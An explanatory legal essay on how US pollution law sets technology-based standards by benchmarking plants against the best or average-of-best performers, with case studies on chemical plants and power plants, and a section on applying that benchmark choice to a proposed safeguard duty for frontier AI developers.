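# Best-performer and average-of-best technology standards in US pollution law, and their fit to frontier AI safeguards

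## Why the law measures plants against other plants

Pollution law in the United States often requires factories, refineries and power plants to control their pollution as well as other plants in their industry already do. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the national rules under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, the two federal statutes that cover most industrial pollution. Many of those rules are technology-based standards, which are legal limits that EPA derives from what existing controls can achieve rather than from how much harm the pollution does.

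A standard of this kind needs a benchmark, the performer or group of performers whose results set the duty for everyone else. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA uses the average of the best plants for one standard and may use the single best plant for a stricter one. Under the Clean Air Act, the minimum standard for hazardous pollutants is the average of the top 12 percent of existing plants, while a new plant must match the best similar one. Policymakers and AI companies face the same choice of benchmark as they debate a legal duty for developers of the most capable models to have adequate safeguards.

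### Limits based on harm and limits based on technology

To set a harm-based standard, the regulator decides how much pollution the surrounding air or river can take, then works out what each plant may release. A technology-based standard instead limits each plant's pollution according to how far available equipment and methods can cut it.

*Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards* (Morag-Levine, 2024) uses fuel ethanol plants as an example. These plants release volatile organic compounds, which help form smog, and fermentation scrubbers can remove much of this pollution. Under a uniform technology rule, every ethanol plant has to use such controls. If the duty depends on local conditions instead, a plant in a relatively clean area is exempt.

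In 1967 President Johnson's administration proposed national emission standards for whole industries. John Gardner, then Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, argued that common limits would be fair to all communities and all competitors. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on air pollution, objected that a national limit would treat a plant in the middle of Death Valley like one in New York. Congress sided with Muskie. Three years later, as Morag-Levine recounts, Muskie worried instead that limits based on feasible controls might not protect people's health. A technology-based standard can impose costs on a plant whose pollution does little damage, and it can leave people in danger when even the best controls are poor.

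The advantage of a technology standard is that the regulator can require a plant to act without first proving how much harm that plant causes. The regulator still needs evidence of what controls can do, and the most convincing evidence usually comes from plants that already run them, so in practice the regulator ends up comparing one plant with another.

### Water: the choice of 1972

Before 1972, the federal water pollution statute focused mainly on harm to the water. States set quality standards for their interstate waters, and officials could act against polluters when the water fell short. In *EPA v. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons the program failed. The standards dealt with "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes" of pollution, federal and state governments shared responsibility for them awkwardly, and enforcement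 was slow and cumbersome. When several factories drained into a river that was too dirty, it was also hard to work backward from the state of the water to decide which factories were responsible and which had to cut their discharges.

Federal officials tried to get around this by reviving the Refuse Act of 1899, which banned discharges into navigable waters without a federal permit. The permits helped, but they covered only industrial polluters, and their conditions were still set to protect water quality rather than to hold each polluter to the smallest discharge it could manage.

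It is harder to say how much of the failure came from the choice of a harm-based standard. *New Legislation for Water Quality*, published in Resources in the months after the 1972 law passed, reported that streams and lakes had generally kept deteriorating over 16 years of federal effort, but added that nobody knew how much worse they would have become without it. EPA's *The Challenge of the Environment* (1972) described the earlier legislation as a "hodgepodge" and counted eleven reorganizations of the federal agencies in charge, so poor administration probably caused some of the failure.

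Congress also blamed the design, and changed it. The 1972 amendments to the statute, now known as the Clean Water Act, put a limit on each point source, meaning any identifiable outlet such as a pipe or a ditch. EPA was to base these limits on technology in two stages. Industrial dischargers had to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available" (BPT) by July 1977, and stricter limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable" (BAT) by July 1983. Permits turned the national limits into obligations for individual plants, so an inspector could check a plant's discharge against its permit without assessing the rest of the river.

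Section 301 of the Act (*Effluent limitations* in the U.S. Code) still requires stricter limits where a river needs them to meet its water quality standard. But good water quality can't justify a looser limit. *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray* (Reed 1982) describes a case in which a state had excused a pulp company from BPT because its untreated discharge had no measurable effect on the water. EPA vetoed the permit, and a federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that such exceptions would bring back the ineffective system that Congress had abandoned.

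The Supreme Court returned to that history in March 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the justices held 5–4 that a permit may not make its holder responsible for the quality of the water that receives the discharge. EPA can still demand more than the technology-based minimum where that is necessary to protect a river, but it has to spell out what the permit holder must do.

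Toxic water pollutants test the two approaches better than the before-and-after comparison does, because EPA tried both under the same statute. The 1972 amendments told EPA to set limits for toxic pollutants based on their toxicity, persistence and degradability. The agency made little progress. Environmental groups began suing in 1973, and a 1976 settlement committed EPA to technology-based limits for 21 industries and 65 pollutants or classes of pollutants. Congress wrote the main parts of that settlement into law in 1977. Meanwhile, Reed reports that EPA had largely put the BPT limits into effect by 1982, although a few were still unfinished five years after the deadline.

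Toxic pollutants remained hard to regulate after the switch. At the time of Reed's account, EPA had proposed BAT rules for 13 industry categories and completed only one. In 1980, EPA administrator Douglas Costle had told a House subcommittee that for many industries the agency lacked the technical and economic history to develop a standard, adequate methods for measuring toxic substances in wastewater, and long-term data on how well treatment worked. Although a technology-based standard doesn't require the regulator to prove harm, someone still has to measure how well the technology performs.

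### Hazardous air pollutants: the choice of 1990

Congress kept a harm-based duty much longer for hazardous air pollutants, which may cause cancer or other serious illness, sometimes at very low concentrations. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to list these pollutants and set emission standards that would provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health."

Scientists could not identify a safe level of exposure for many carcinogens, such as vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics. Taken literally, an ample margin of safety for such a substance meant zero emissions, which would have closed whole sectors of industry and put many people out of work. EPA also struggled to defend any particular limit where data on health effects were thin or ambiguous. Morag-Levine calls the mandate "nearly impossible to implement" and reports that, out of hundreds of candidates, EPA listed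 eight pollutants between 1970 and 1990 and regulated seven.

In 1990 Congress itself listed 189 pollutants in the statute and told EPA to set standards based on maximum achievable control technology (MACT). It did this partly to speed up regulation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* explains. EPA had to issue standards for forty categories of plants within two years, and the schedule was meant to put all the controls in place within ten, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

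Congress kept the safety test as a second step. Within eight years of setting a MACT standard, EPA must assess the residual risk, the danger to health that remains after plants comply. If that danger is too great, EPA must add limits that provide the same ample margin of safety. Congress in effect reversed the order of work so that plants would make the cuts already known to be possible while the harder argument about safety continued.

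Congress converted only part of the Clean Air Act to technology standards. For widespread pollutants such as ozone and lead, the law still begins with national air quality goals. For the sulfur dioxide that causes acid rain, the 1990 amendments created a market in pollution allowances.

### Sources, categories and numbers

In both statutes, a source is a plant or unit that emits or discharges pollution, such as a boiler, a kiln or a factory. The MACT rules apply chiefly to major sources, which emit or could emit at least 10 tons a year of one hazardous air pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* also separates new sources from existing ones. For hazardous air pollutants, a source is new if its construction or reconstruction starts after EPA first proposes the relevant standard. The difference matters because a company can design a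 new plant around the best controls, but may have to fit them into an old plant's existing equipment and buildings.

EPA does not compare a brick kiln with an oil refinery. It sorts similar sources into categories, often divides these into subcategories, and regulates each group together. The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2007 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, shows how fine the sorting can be. The case concerned more than 500 brick kilns and more than 50 ceramics kilns. EPA had split the brick kilns into three subcategories and the ceramics kilns into four, by size and by type of kiln, and had then divided each subcategory into new and existing kilns. That made fourteen groups, each with its own "best." (The court struck down the standards because of the way EPA had set the limits.)

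The rule for each group is usually a numerical limit. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* describes how the agency sets these limits for water. EPA gathers information on an industry's practices, discharges, available treatment methods and finances. It then identifies a model technology and bases the limit on how well that technology performs. A plant can meet the limit with the model technology or by using different equipment, changing its process or switching materials. MACT standards leave companies similar freedom, so they can look for the cheapest way to comply.

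A numerical limit depends on accurate measurement. For water, EPA cannot enforce one without an approved test method for the pollutant. Both statutes therefore let EPA require particular practices, such as a maintenance procedure or the use of cleaner fuel, when a numerical limit will not work.

Of the four benchmarks in the table, the two in the Clean Air Act are MACT floors, the least strict limits the law allows. EPA calculates them without regard to cost. It may then set a stricter "beyond-the-floor" standard, but only after weighing cost and other factors.

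| Benchmark | Who must meet it | Whose performance sets the level | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPT (Clean Water Act) | Existing plants that discharge directly into water | The average of the best plants | EPA weighs total cost against the reduction in pollution |
| BAT (Clean Water Act) | Existing direct dischargers, for toxic and other nonconventional pollutants | The best performance that is economically achievable, which may be that of a single plant | EPA considers cost, and the industry must be able to afford the standard |
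| MACT floor, existing sources (Clean Air Act) | Existing major sources of hazardous air pollutants | The average of the best-performing 12 percent of existing sources | None |
| MACT floor, new sources (Clean Air Act) | New major sources of hazardous air pollutants | The best-controlled similar source | None |

### The question for AI safeguards

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of severe harm from such a model, such as a filter against misuse, protection of the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), or monitoring of what the model does. A safeguard duty would legally require adequate safeguards. OpenAI proposed one such duty in June 2026, under which federal law would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks, "implement appropriate safeguards"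 and explain why the remaining risks are under control. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal does not define "severe risk," and that experts have no agreed way to measure some of the dangers it names, including loss of control over an AI system. A regulator who tried to define "appropriate" by the harm prevented would face a problem much like the one EPA had with its ample margin of safety.

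The alternative is to define it by what other developers do, but then the law has to specify which developers to compare against. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. An average of the best performers among 500 brick kilns does not depend much on any one owner, but an average among five developers would shift noticeably whenever one of them changed its practice. A rule that follows the best of the five could turn one company's decisions into law for its four rivals. If the statute leaves the comparison open, each developer can choose the rival that makes its own safeguards look adequate. Muskie's worry applies here too, since all five could have weak safeguards and the best of them would still set the standard.

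## Best practicable technology: the average of the best plants

Industrial plants had to meet the standard of best practicable control technology (BPT) by July 1977. Congress did not define BPT, but in 33 USC 1314 it told EPA to determine how much each category of plants could reduce its pollution by applying BPT, and it listed the factors EPA had to consider.

To set the standard, EPA must weigh the total cost of the technology against the pollution it would remove. It must also consider the age of equipment and facilities, the manufacturing process, the engineering of the possible controls, any process changes the plants would need, and environmental effects other than those on water quality, including energy use. EPA may add other factors it considers appropriate.

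The phrase "average of the best" comes from the legislative history, the statements and reports members of Congress produced while passing the law, rather than from this text. Senator Muskie, the main Senate sponsor, said that EPA should base BPT on the "average of the best performance by plants of various sizes, ages, and unit processes" in each industry. EPA adopted the idea and still describes it as its traditional practice. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated it as a requirement, although the judges cited only Muskie's statement and a Senate report for it.

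Muskie also said the comparison of cost with benefit should restrain EPA only where the last increment of pollution control would cost an amount "wholly out of proportion" to what it achieved. He explained that the test was this narrow because the legislators who negotiated the final bill wanted the same limits for every plant in a category and did not want EPA to have to consider where each plant was, how its discharge affected the local water, or whether it could afford the controls. Such local questions had slowed the program before 1972.

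Neither the statute nor Muskie's statement specifies how many plants count as the best, or which plants they should be compared with. EPA had to settle these questions when it wrote limits for the chemical industry, and both sides took the agency to court.

### Choosing the best chemical plants

EPA's *Organic Chemicals and Plastics and Synthetic Fibers Category Effluent Limitations Guidelines* (1987) covers about 1,000 plants that make more than 25,000 products. EPA first issued limits for these industries between 1974 and 1976, but a federal appeals court sent important parts back to the agency, which withdrew nearly all the rest. For the next decade, officials wrote permits for individual plants using their professional judgment. EPA issued the national BPT limits ten years after the deadline for meeting them.

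The BPT part of the rule covered conventional pollutants, which are also common in sewage. It set limits on two main measures. Biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) is the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down organic waste, which can leave too little for fish. Total suspended solids (TSS) are the particles floating in the water.

EPA first chose a model technology, biological treatment followed by a clarifier. Microorganisms digest the waste in tanks or lagoons, and the remaining solids settle out in the clarifier. Of the 304 plants that discharged directly into water, 156 had this technology. EPA had usable data from 99 plants whose only end-of-pipe treatment was biological.

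EPA then screened those 99 plants with its "editing criteria." A plant passed if it removed at least 95 percent of its BOD, or if the BOD in its discharge averaged no more than 40 milligrams per liter over the long term. EPA accepted either result because a plant with very strong waste might remove 95 percent and still discharge more than 40 milligrams per liter, while one with weak waste might stay under 40 without removing 95 percent. Some plants also had not measured their incoming waste, so EPA could not calculate how much they removed. Seventy-one plants passed, and EPA used their results to set the BOD limits. For TSS, it added a condition that left 61.

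The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that 71 of 99 plants, or 72 percent, can't be "the best" of the group. The Fifth Circuit replied that the right denominator was the 304 plants EPA had started with. The 71 were therefore about 23 percent of the industry, which the court held was not unreasonably broad.

The court was right about the denominator, but it overstated how selective the first cut was. It described the model technology as one that 99 plants used, and the other 205 as plants that EPA had already weeded out. By EPA's own count, at least 57 of those 205 also had the technology. Seventeen plants with additional ponds and 11 with additional filters were outside the 99 but passed the same BOD screen, and EPA analyzed them separately. The 71 were therefore plants that used the chosen technology, supplied enough data and cleared a minimum level of performance,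 not the top 23 percent in a ranking of the whole industry. They make up 46 percent of the 156 plants known to have the technology.

### Whether the best have to beat the median

NRDC's second objection was that a plant could count as one of the best while doing worse than the median plant with data on both BOD removal (95.8 percent) and discharge (29 milligrams per liter). The Fifth Circuit answered that these medians described the 99 plants with biological treatment, not the industry as a whole. That answer supports the rule only if the comparison group is the whole industry, because NRDC's description was accurate within the 99.

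When EPA issued the rule, it had defended itself differently. It denied that the best performers had to be better than the median, and said that choosing them required engineering judgment, guided by the numbers. Its strongest evidence was the variation between products. The median discharge was 14 milligrams per liter at plants making rayon and other fibers, but 42.5 at plants making organic chemicals, whose waste is often harder to treat. A cutoff of 29 would have excluded most of the organic chemical plants, including some that ran their treatment well, unless they qualified on percentage removal.

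EPA considered dealing with this by setting a separate cutoff for each type of product, but decided against it, mainly because many plants made a mixture of products and fitted no single group. It did tighten the cutoff from an initially proposed 50 milligrams to 40. It also checked whether a single cutoff was too easy on the cleaner groups by recalculating the averages with cutoffs of 30, 35, 40 and 50. The results for fibers and for thermoplastics (plastics that soften when heated) hardly changed, so NRDC's preferred approach would probably have made less difference for those products than the argument implies.

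The timing of the data also helps explain why so many plants passed. EPA used mostly 1980 data, and by then many plants had improved their treatment to comply with their individual permits. Industry groups called this unfair because the agency was using improvements it had demanded earlier to justify a tougher standard. EPA replied that the law allowed it to use current information and that good plants had used the same technology in the 1970s. It acknowledged that many of the 71 plants would have failed the screen in the mid-1970s.

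The standard was not easy to meet, even though it was based on a large group of "best" plants. EPA estimated that about 70 percent of the industry would have to upgrade. Of the plants whose data it had used, only 23 were already meeting their own long-term targets. This is a normal result of averaging, because some of the plants in the average perform worse than it and then have to catch up.

### From an average to a permit limit

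EPA sorted products into seven groups, including rayon, thermoplastics and high-volume organic chemicals. Since most plants made products from more than one group, it used regression to estimate the average discharge associated with each group. A permit writer combines these averages in proportion to how much of each group a plant makes.

Even a well-run treatment system discharges more pollution on some days than on others, so EPA multiplied the long-term average by a variability factor. It calculated the factors from daily measurements at 21 plants for BOD and 20 for TSS. In a hypothetical case, a plant with a long-term average of 30 milligrams per liter and a daily factor of 3 would have a daily limit of 90. The operator would still need to design the system to average 30, because a plant that averaged 90 would often exceed the limit.

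Companies including Goodyear and DuPont argued that these calculations were unfair to plants in cold places, where the microbes work more slowly. But northern plants had the highest removal over the year, 98 percent, and in one set of plants the southern ones lost about 5 percent of their efficiency in winter while the northern ones lost little. The Fifth Circuit accepted EPA's conclusion that design and operation mattered more than climate. The comparison between plants was useful here because it let EPA check a claim that the standard was impossible against plants that operated in the same conditions.

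EPA also left some plants out of the variability calculation because their permits allowed weaker performance in winter. These plants had no reason to perform equally well all year, so their results did not show what the technology could do. Any benchmark built from existing performance can understate what is achievable in this way, because plants may be performing only as well as their regulators require.

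Four companies wanted looser limits because they treated their waste in ponds, which grew algae that added solids to the water. The court refused because their factories and raw waste were like everyone else's, and they had chosen a less effective treatment. A plant with unusual wastewater could apply for a variance, but a weak control system did not excuse a plant from a standard that better systems could meet.

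### What counts as too expensive

EPA estimated that the 304 plants were discharging about 161 million pounds of BOD and suspended solids a year. The BPT limits would remove 108 million pounds of that at an annual cost of $76.6 million, or 71 cents a pound, after an initial investment of $215.8 million. The industry had been spending 38 cents a pound on the pollution it already removed.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association argued that a near doubling of the price showed EPA had gone too far. It proposed a "knee-of-the-curve" test. A graph of cost against pollution removed usually rises gently and then bends sharply upward, because the last bit of pollution is the hardest to remove. The association said the bend should mark the strictest limit EPA could set.

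The Fifth Circuit rejected the test partly because the statute contains no such rule and no numerical ratio. The statute requires EPA to consider total cost in relation to benefits, and earlier decisions had held that Congress did not want the cost of compliance to be EPA's main concern. In 1972 Congress also expected BPT to close plants and eliminate between 50,000 and 125,000 jobs. The court left EPA to decide when the returns from further treatment became too small.

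The association's graph also had a problem. It plotted cost per pound against the percentage of pollution removed, which EPA said made the curve look misleadingly steep. On the association's figures, the rule raised removal from 96 to 99 percent. This cut the pollution left in the water from 4 percent of the original amount to 1 percent, though it looks like a small gain for a lot of money when expressed as the percentage removed. EPA's estimates in pounds show a similar drop, of about two thirds of the remaining discharge.

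At 71 cents a pound, the cost was low compared with other BPT rules. EPA had set BPT limits that cost $9.66 a pound for small dairy receiving stations and $12.72 for one group of plastics processors. If both 71 cents and $12.72 can pass the same test, an industry will have trouble showing that any particular cost is "wholly out of proportion." But the chemicals case was not a difficult one for the test, because EPA predicted that the BPT limits would close no plants, eliminate no jobs, and have significant financial effects on 8 of the 209 plants it analyzed.

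EPA's economic study for the same rule illustrates what Muskie was trying to avoid. The agency compared benefits with costs on three waterways, using the cost of the stricter limits for toxic pollutants. On the Kanawha River, it estimated annual benefits of between $0.1 million and $2.7 million, against costs of $1.5 million. On the Houston Ship Channel, the benefits it could value were below $1 million, largely because heavy shipping left little room for the fishing and boating that EPA was counting, while the costs were $8.8 million. A local cost-benefit test might have kept the limits on the Kanawha and dropped them on the Ship Channel, but under the test Congress chose, plants on both had to meet the same standard.

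The "knee" argument fits better with another standard, best conventional pollutant control technology (BCT), which Congress created in 1977. By then BPT had improved water quality considerably, and some members of Congress were concerned about requiring "treatment for treatment's sake," according to the Fourth Circuit's *American Paper Institute v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1981). BCT replaced the stricter BAT standard for conventional pollutants. It may not be looser than BPT, and EPA can make it stricter only if the extra cost is reasonable. EPA's first method compared industry's cost per pound with what public sewage plants paid for a similar improvement, but the court held that the statute also required a test of industry's costs against the benefits. EPA's *Best Conventional Pollutant Control Technology; Effluent Limitations Guidelines* (1986) contains both tests.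 Where good long-term data exist, an upgrade must cost less than 25 cents a pound in 1976 dollars. Its cost per pound must also be less than 1.29 times what the industry paid per pound to reach BPT. When EPA applied the tests to a group of mostly food-processing and mineral industries that year, it found stricter limits reasonable for only seven subcategories, four of them in seafood.

### When even the best plants do badly

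An average of the best plants is a poor standard if even those plants perform badly. Where performance across an industry is "uniformly inadequate," EPA may set BPT at a level that no plant in the industry has reached, as long as it finds that the necessary technology can be practically applied there. That technology can come from another industry. The rule partly addresses the worry that a small group of companies, such as frontier AI developers, could all perform poorly and still set their own standard. But it depends on someone else having a better method that will work in the new setting.

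The chemicals rule shows how hard that can be to establish. NRDC wanted EPA to go beyond biological treatment and require either polishing ponds, where more solids settle out, or filters. Some chemical plants already had them. The plants with ponds that EPA studied had average BOD only 2 milligrams per liter lower than plants without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. EPA concluded that most of the companies had added ponds to make up for weak treatment earlier in the process. The better-performing plants with filters had a median of 32 milligrams of suspended solids per liter, compared with 30 for plants that used only biological treatment and a clarifier.

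One commenter suggested that EPA use data from domestic sewage plants, where filters worked better. EPA declined because it suspected that solids from chemical plants broke into finer particles that slipped through the filters, although it admitted that it wasn't certain. The Fifth Circuit deferred to its judgment. EPA's decision was cautious, but the agency had direct evidence that filters added little at chemical plants, and it had already found 71 chemical plants that it considered good, so it did not need to look elsewhere for a standard.

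EPA was more willing to borrow data from another industry for the same rule's BAT limits on toxic pollutants. It had too little suitable data from chemical plants on most toxic metals, so it used results from metal-finishing plants, which removed the metals by adding chemicals that turn them from dissolved form into solids.

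## Best available technology: the single best plant

Best available technology economically achievable (BAT) is the stricter second stage of the 1972 program. It applies to toxic pollutants, such as mercury and benzene, and to pollutants that are neither toxic nor conventional, such as ammonia. Congress eventually extended the original 1983 deadline to March 31, 1989.

*33 USC 1311* requires BAT to bring "reasonable further progress" toward the national goal of eliminating all discharges of pollutants. EPA must require zero discharge if it finds this technically and economically feasible for a category of plants, a requirement Congress did not attach to BPT.

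### How the factors differ from BPT

Section 1314 of the U.S. Code lists what EPA must consider for each standard, and the two lists are nearly identical.

| Factor | BPT | BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Total cost in relation to the benefits of reducing the discharge | The cost of achieving the reduction |
| Age of equipment and facilities | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturing process, and changes to it | Yes | Yes |
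| Engineering of the possible controls | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental effects other than on water quality, including energy use | Yes | Yes |
| Other factors EPA considers appropriate | Yes | Yes |

For BAT, EPA has to consider what the controls cost and whether the industry can afford them, but it does not have to show that the cleaner water is worth the money. Congress also described BAT more broadly, to include "process and procedure innovations" and operating methods as well as treatment. EPA can therefore base a limit on a cleaner way of making the product, even if few plants in the industry use it.

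A dispute over coastal oil and gas wells shows how little the benefits count in setting BAT. Wells bring up salty "produced water" along with the oil, and it contains benzene and other toxic chemicals. In 1996 EPA banned most coastal operators from discharging it. Texas and its oil producers objected that EPA had estimated the reduction in pollution from an unrepresentative study of ten facilities. Judge Davis (1998) replied for the Fifth Circuit in *Texas Oil & Gas Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that even serious flaws in the study could not overturn the ban, because EPA did not need the estimate to set BAT. He pointed out that operators could comply by injecting the water back underground, which costs the same whether it prevents three million pounds of pollution a year or three pounds.

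### One plant in theory, several in the calculation

Like "average of the best," the phrase "single best plant" is not in the statute. In the chemicals case, the Fifth Circuit wrote that Congress intended BAT limits to reflect "the single best-performing plant in an industrial field." Davis repeated the sentence nine years later, and the Fifth Circuit relied on it again in 2019.

EPA usually draws on more than one plant when it calculates the limits. For the chemicals rule, it averaged the long-term discharge of the best plant or plants that used the chosen technology, then applied a variability factor, as it had for BPT. To get a plant's daily factor, EPA estimated the level that its discharge stayed under 99 percent of the time and divided that level by the plant's average. For the monthly factor, it used the 95 percent level. It then averaged the factors from different plants, which gave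 the industry a looser limit than the steadiest plant's factor would have.

The number of plants EPA used depended on the data. EPA based its limits for phenol, a toxic chemical that microbes digest easily, on 178 samples from 23 plants. For one of its two sets of limits on polynuclear aromatics, a family of toxic compounds, it used a single plant, 1293T. Manufacturers disputed the detection threshold EPA had assumed for that plant, but the court upheld the limits. For benzo(k)fluoranthene, one of these compounds, the limits were a daily maximum of 47 parts per billion and a monthly average of 19, and the plant had met both.

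EPA also left some of the cleanest plants out of the variability factor, because their discharges consistently contained too little of a pollutant to detect and EPA could not measure how much the discharges varied. When it calculated averages, it treated an undetectable amount as the smallest detectable one, generally 10 parts per billion. Both choices made the limits easier to meet. In the chemicals rule, then, EPA used the single best plant mainly as a guide to how ambitious the technology should be, and did not require other companies to match the lowest reading any plant had recorded.

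### What counts as available

A technology can be available for BAT even if hardly anyone in the industry uses it. EPA based limits on a single plant, 1293T, for example. The Fifth Circuit went further in a 1988 case brought by the American Petroleum Institute, saying that a process could qualify even if only an unrelated industry used it, or if nobody did. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted to advance pollution control, which it could not do if EPA had to wait for the industry to move first.

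When EPA issued new rules for power plants in 2015, it said that BAT could also rest on small-scale tests, pilot studies or plants abroad. It cited two decisions from 1976, including Judge Robb's opinion on pulp and paper mills. The Fourth Circuit also endorsed the use of pilot plants in a case on metal producers, where it described the model for BAT as a "beacon to show what is possible." These general statements of principle don't settle how much evidence EPA needs before it can assume that a technology that works in a small trial will work at full scale.

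Courts have demanded more of EPA's standards for new plants, which rest on technology that is "demonstrated" as well as available. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), a court reviewing rules for the steel industry let EPA set the new-plant standard at the same level as BAT. But it sent back the limits on water flow for three steelmaking processes because it doubted that anyone had demonstrated the necessary technology. In the chemicals case, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit faulted EPA for overlooking a stricter option. It found it arbitrary that EPA had not considered recycling wastewater at new plants, given the evidence that recycling worked and removed much more pollution.

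An available technology must also be affordable for the industry that must use it. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Kennecott v. EPA* summarizes a challenge by the secondary lead industry, which recovers lead from scrap. EPA had based the industry's limits partly on filtration, which it had not required of other industries. The court upheld the limits because EPA had studied the cost and economic impact for this industry in particular.

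### What counts as economically achievable

EPA has to find that the category or subcategory as a whole can afford BAT, but not that every company can. In the produced water case, EPA expected other state and federal rules to leave only 14 of 876 coastal facilities able to discharge lawfully by January 1997. Six of those 14 were outside Cook Inlet, Alaska, and EPA concluded that the ban would close none of the six.

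EPA also tested a harsher scenario in which 164 dischargers in Texas and Louisiana were not subject to the other rules and had to pay to comply with this one. Up to 94 wells, about 2 percent of those along the Gulf coast, might then shut in the first year, and as many as four firms might fail. EPA still considered the ban affordable, and the court agreed.

Although Davis cited the single best plant, this was an easy case for EPA because the ban required the remaining operators to do what most of the industry already did. At least 62 percent of the facilities in Texas and Louisiana had stopped discharging produced water, as had every coastal facility in the other states except those in Cook Inlet.

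EPA made an exception for Cook Inlet. The rock there is generally unsuitable for injection, there are few places on land to take the waste, and the platforms stand in deep water. A ban on discharging drilling waste would have cost the Cook Inlet operators an extra $8.2 million a year, while it cost other coastal operators nothing. EPA instead let them discharge treated produced water with up to 42 milligrams of oil and grease per liter on any one day. Environmental groups sued over the exception and lost.

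The case also shows that EPA must consider every factor on the statutory list but can decide how much weight to give each one and can work from imperfect information. Texas producers complained that EPA had not surveyed wells drilled before 1980, even though older wells bring up more water and cost more to bring into compliance. The court accepted an estimate based on newer wells with similarly low oil production.

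In the chemicals rule, EPA used its discretion to set BAT no higher than BPT for the smallest direct dischargers, so their standard remains the average of the best plants, however well the single best one performs. *Sec. 414.83* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers specialty organic chemicals, applies this exception to plants that make no more than five million pounds a year of all the products under the rule. EPA declares the BPT level of treatment to be the best technology economically achievable for these plants. Cost is the likely reason, since EPA refused a similar exemption to small plants that discharged into public sewage systems on the ground that the economic impact on them was not disproportionate.

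### Why settling ponds failed the test

EPA equated BAT with BPT again in its 2015 rules for steam electric power plants, this time without relying on cost. The previous rules, from 1982, assumed plants would hold wastewater in ponds while solids sank to the bottom. Ponds do little to remove dissolved metals, and EPA itself called them "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants. It rejected them for five kinds of wastewater and based the new limits on better methods, such as treating the metals chemically or handling ash without water.

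But EPA kept ponds as BAT for leachate, the liquid that seeps through coal ash in landfills and ponds, and for "legacy" wastewater, which plants had generated before the new limits took effect. Southwestern Electric Power Company and other utilities sued over the stricter parts of the rule, while environmental groups challenged these two exceptions. In April 2019 the Fifth Circuit struck down both.

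The judges relied mainly on EPA's own findings. EPA had said it lacked data on how well other methods would treat legacy wastewater, because plants often mixed several kinds of wastewater. Yet it knew of several plants that used chemical treatment on such mixtures, and had decades of evidence that ponds worked badly. The court held that a lack of data about a better technology did not make a poor one the best available. If EPA could not set a national limit, it could have left the decision to the officials who write permits for individual plants.

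EPA argued that leachate was only about 3 percent of the industry's pollution and that the agency's stricter limits on other wastewater already brought reasonable progress. The court answered that the statute does not let EPA excuse one source of pollution because it has regulated another. The small percentage was also misleading, because power plants pollute so much that their leachate alone would rank as the country's 18th-largest industrial source of water pollution, ahead of all coal mining. EPA knew of no plant that treated leachate chemically, but plants treated similar wastewater that way, and the agency had acknowledged that the method was available for leachate too.

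Under the decision, EPA can still set BAT equal to BPT, but it must give a reason that accounts for the differences between the standards. The court found no such reason in the 2015 rule. The exception for small chemical producers is easier to defend if EPA based it on what those producers could afford, since the statute makes affordability part of BAT.

### Zero discharge, and the retreat on leachate

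In May 2024, EPA moved much closer to the statute's goal by requiring zero discharge for three kinds of power plant wastewater: water from the scrubbers that remove sulfur from exhaust gas, water that carries ash from the bottom of boilers, and leachate that plants collect. For "unmanaged" leachate, which escapes into groundwater, it set numerical limits on mercury and arsenic instead. Plants that planned to retire by 2028 or 2034 could meet older standards, according to *Power Plant Effluent Limits* (2026), a timeline from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

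Both sides challenged the rule in the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court. States and utilities argued that it depended on technologies the industry could not afford (Lyskawa 2024, *EPA Effluent Rule Is Fatally Flawed, 8th Circ. Told*). Other challengers argued that EPA should have required zero discharge for unmanaged leachate and had inflated the cost of doing so. EPA defended the rule in January 2025, just before the change of administration, but announced in March that it would reconsider it.

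In December 2025 the agency extended many of the deadlines, citing rising demand for electricity, including from AI data centers, but left the technologies behind the limits unchanged. In a proposal published in May, *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), EPA called the 2024 limits for unmanaged leachate economically unachievable. It said its earlier estimate had omitted the cost of capturing and pumping the contaminated groundwater, and might not have allowed for closed power plants that no longer earn revenue. Wastewater Digest's *EPA proposes revised steam electric wastewater discharge limits* reports that permit writers could set limits site by site instead. The change would save the industry between $446 million and $1.09 billion a year. In *EPN Comments on Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former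 EPA staff, described the proposal as an exemption from the mercury and arsenic limits.

EPA estimates that between 63 and 111 power plants may be discharging unmanaged leachate, and that at least seven already pump it out and treat it. Those seven are good evidence that treatment is available, but not that every plant could meet the 2024 limits. The dispute is therefore largely about whether plants can afford treatment, and EPA can weaken a BAT standard by changing its cost estimate even when the best plants perform as well as before.

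The proposal would keep the zero-discharge requirements for the other three kinds of wastewater. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit paused the lawsuits over the 2024 rule until 30 days after EPA publishes a final decision on unmanaged leachate. EPA expected to make that decision by the end of the year. Separate lawsuits over the extended deadlines went to the Second Circuit.

### When the best plant is hard to copy

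A plant may lead its industry because its waste is unusually easy to treat. The wastewater at DuPont's Chambers Works contained 50 of the 63 toxic pollutants in the chemicals rule, and DuPont argued that EPA had taken its data from plants with simpler waste. The Fifth Circuit replied that EPA did not have to fit national limits to one plant and that DuPont could apply for a variance, but its answer did not settle whether the model plants were typical.

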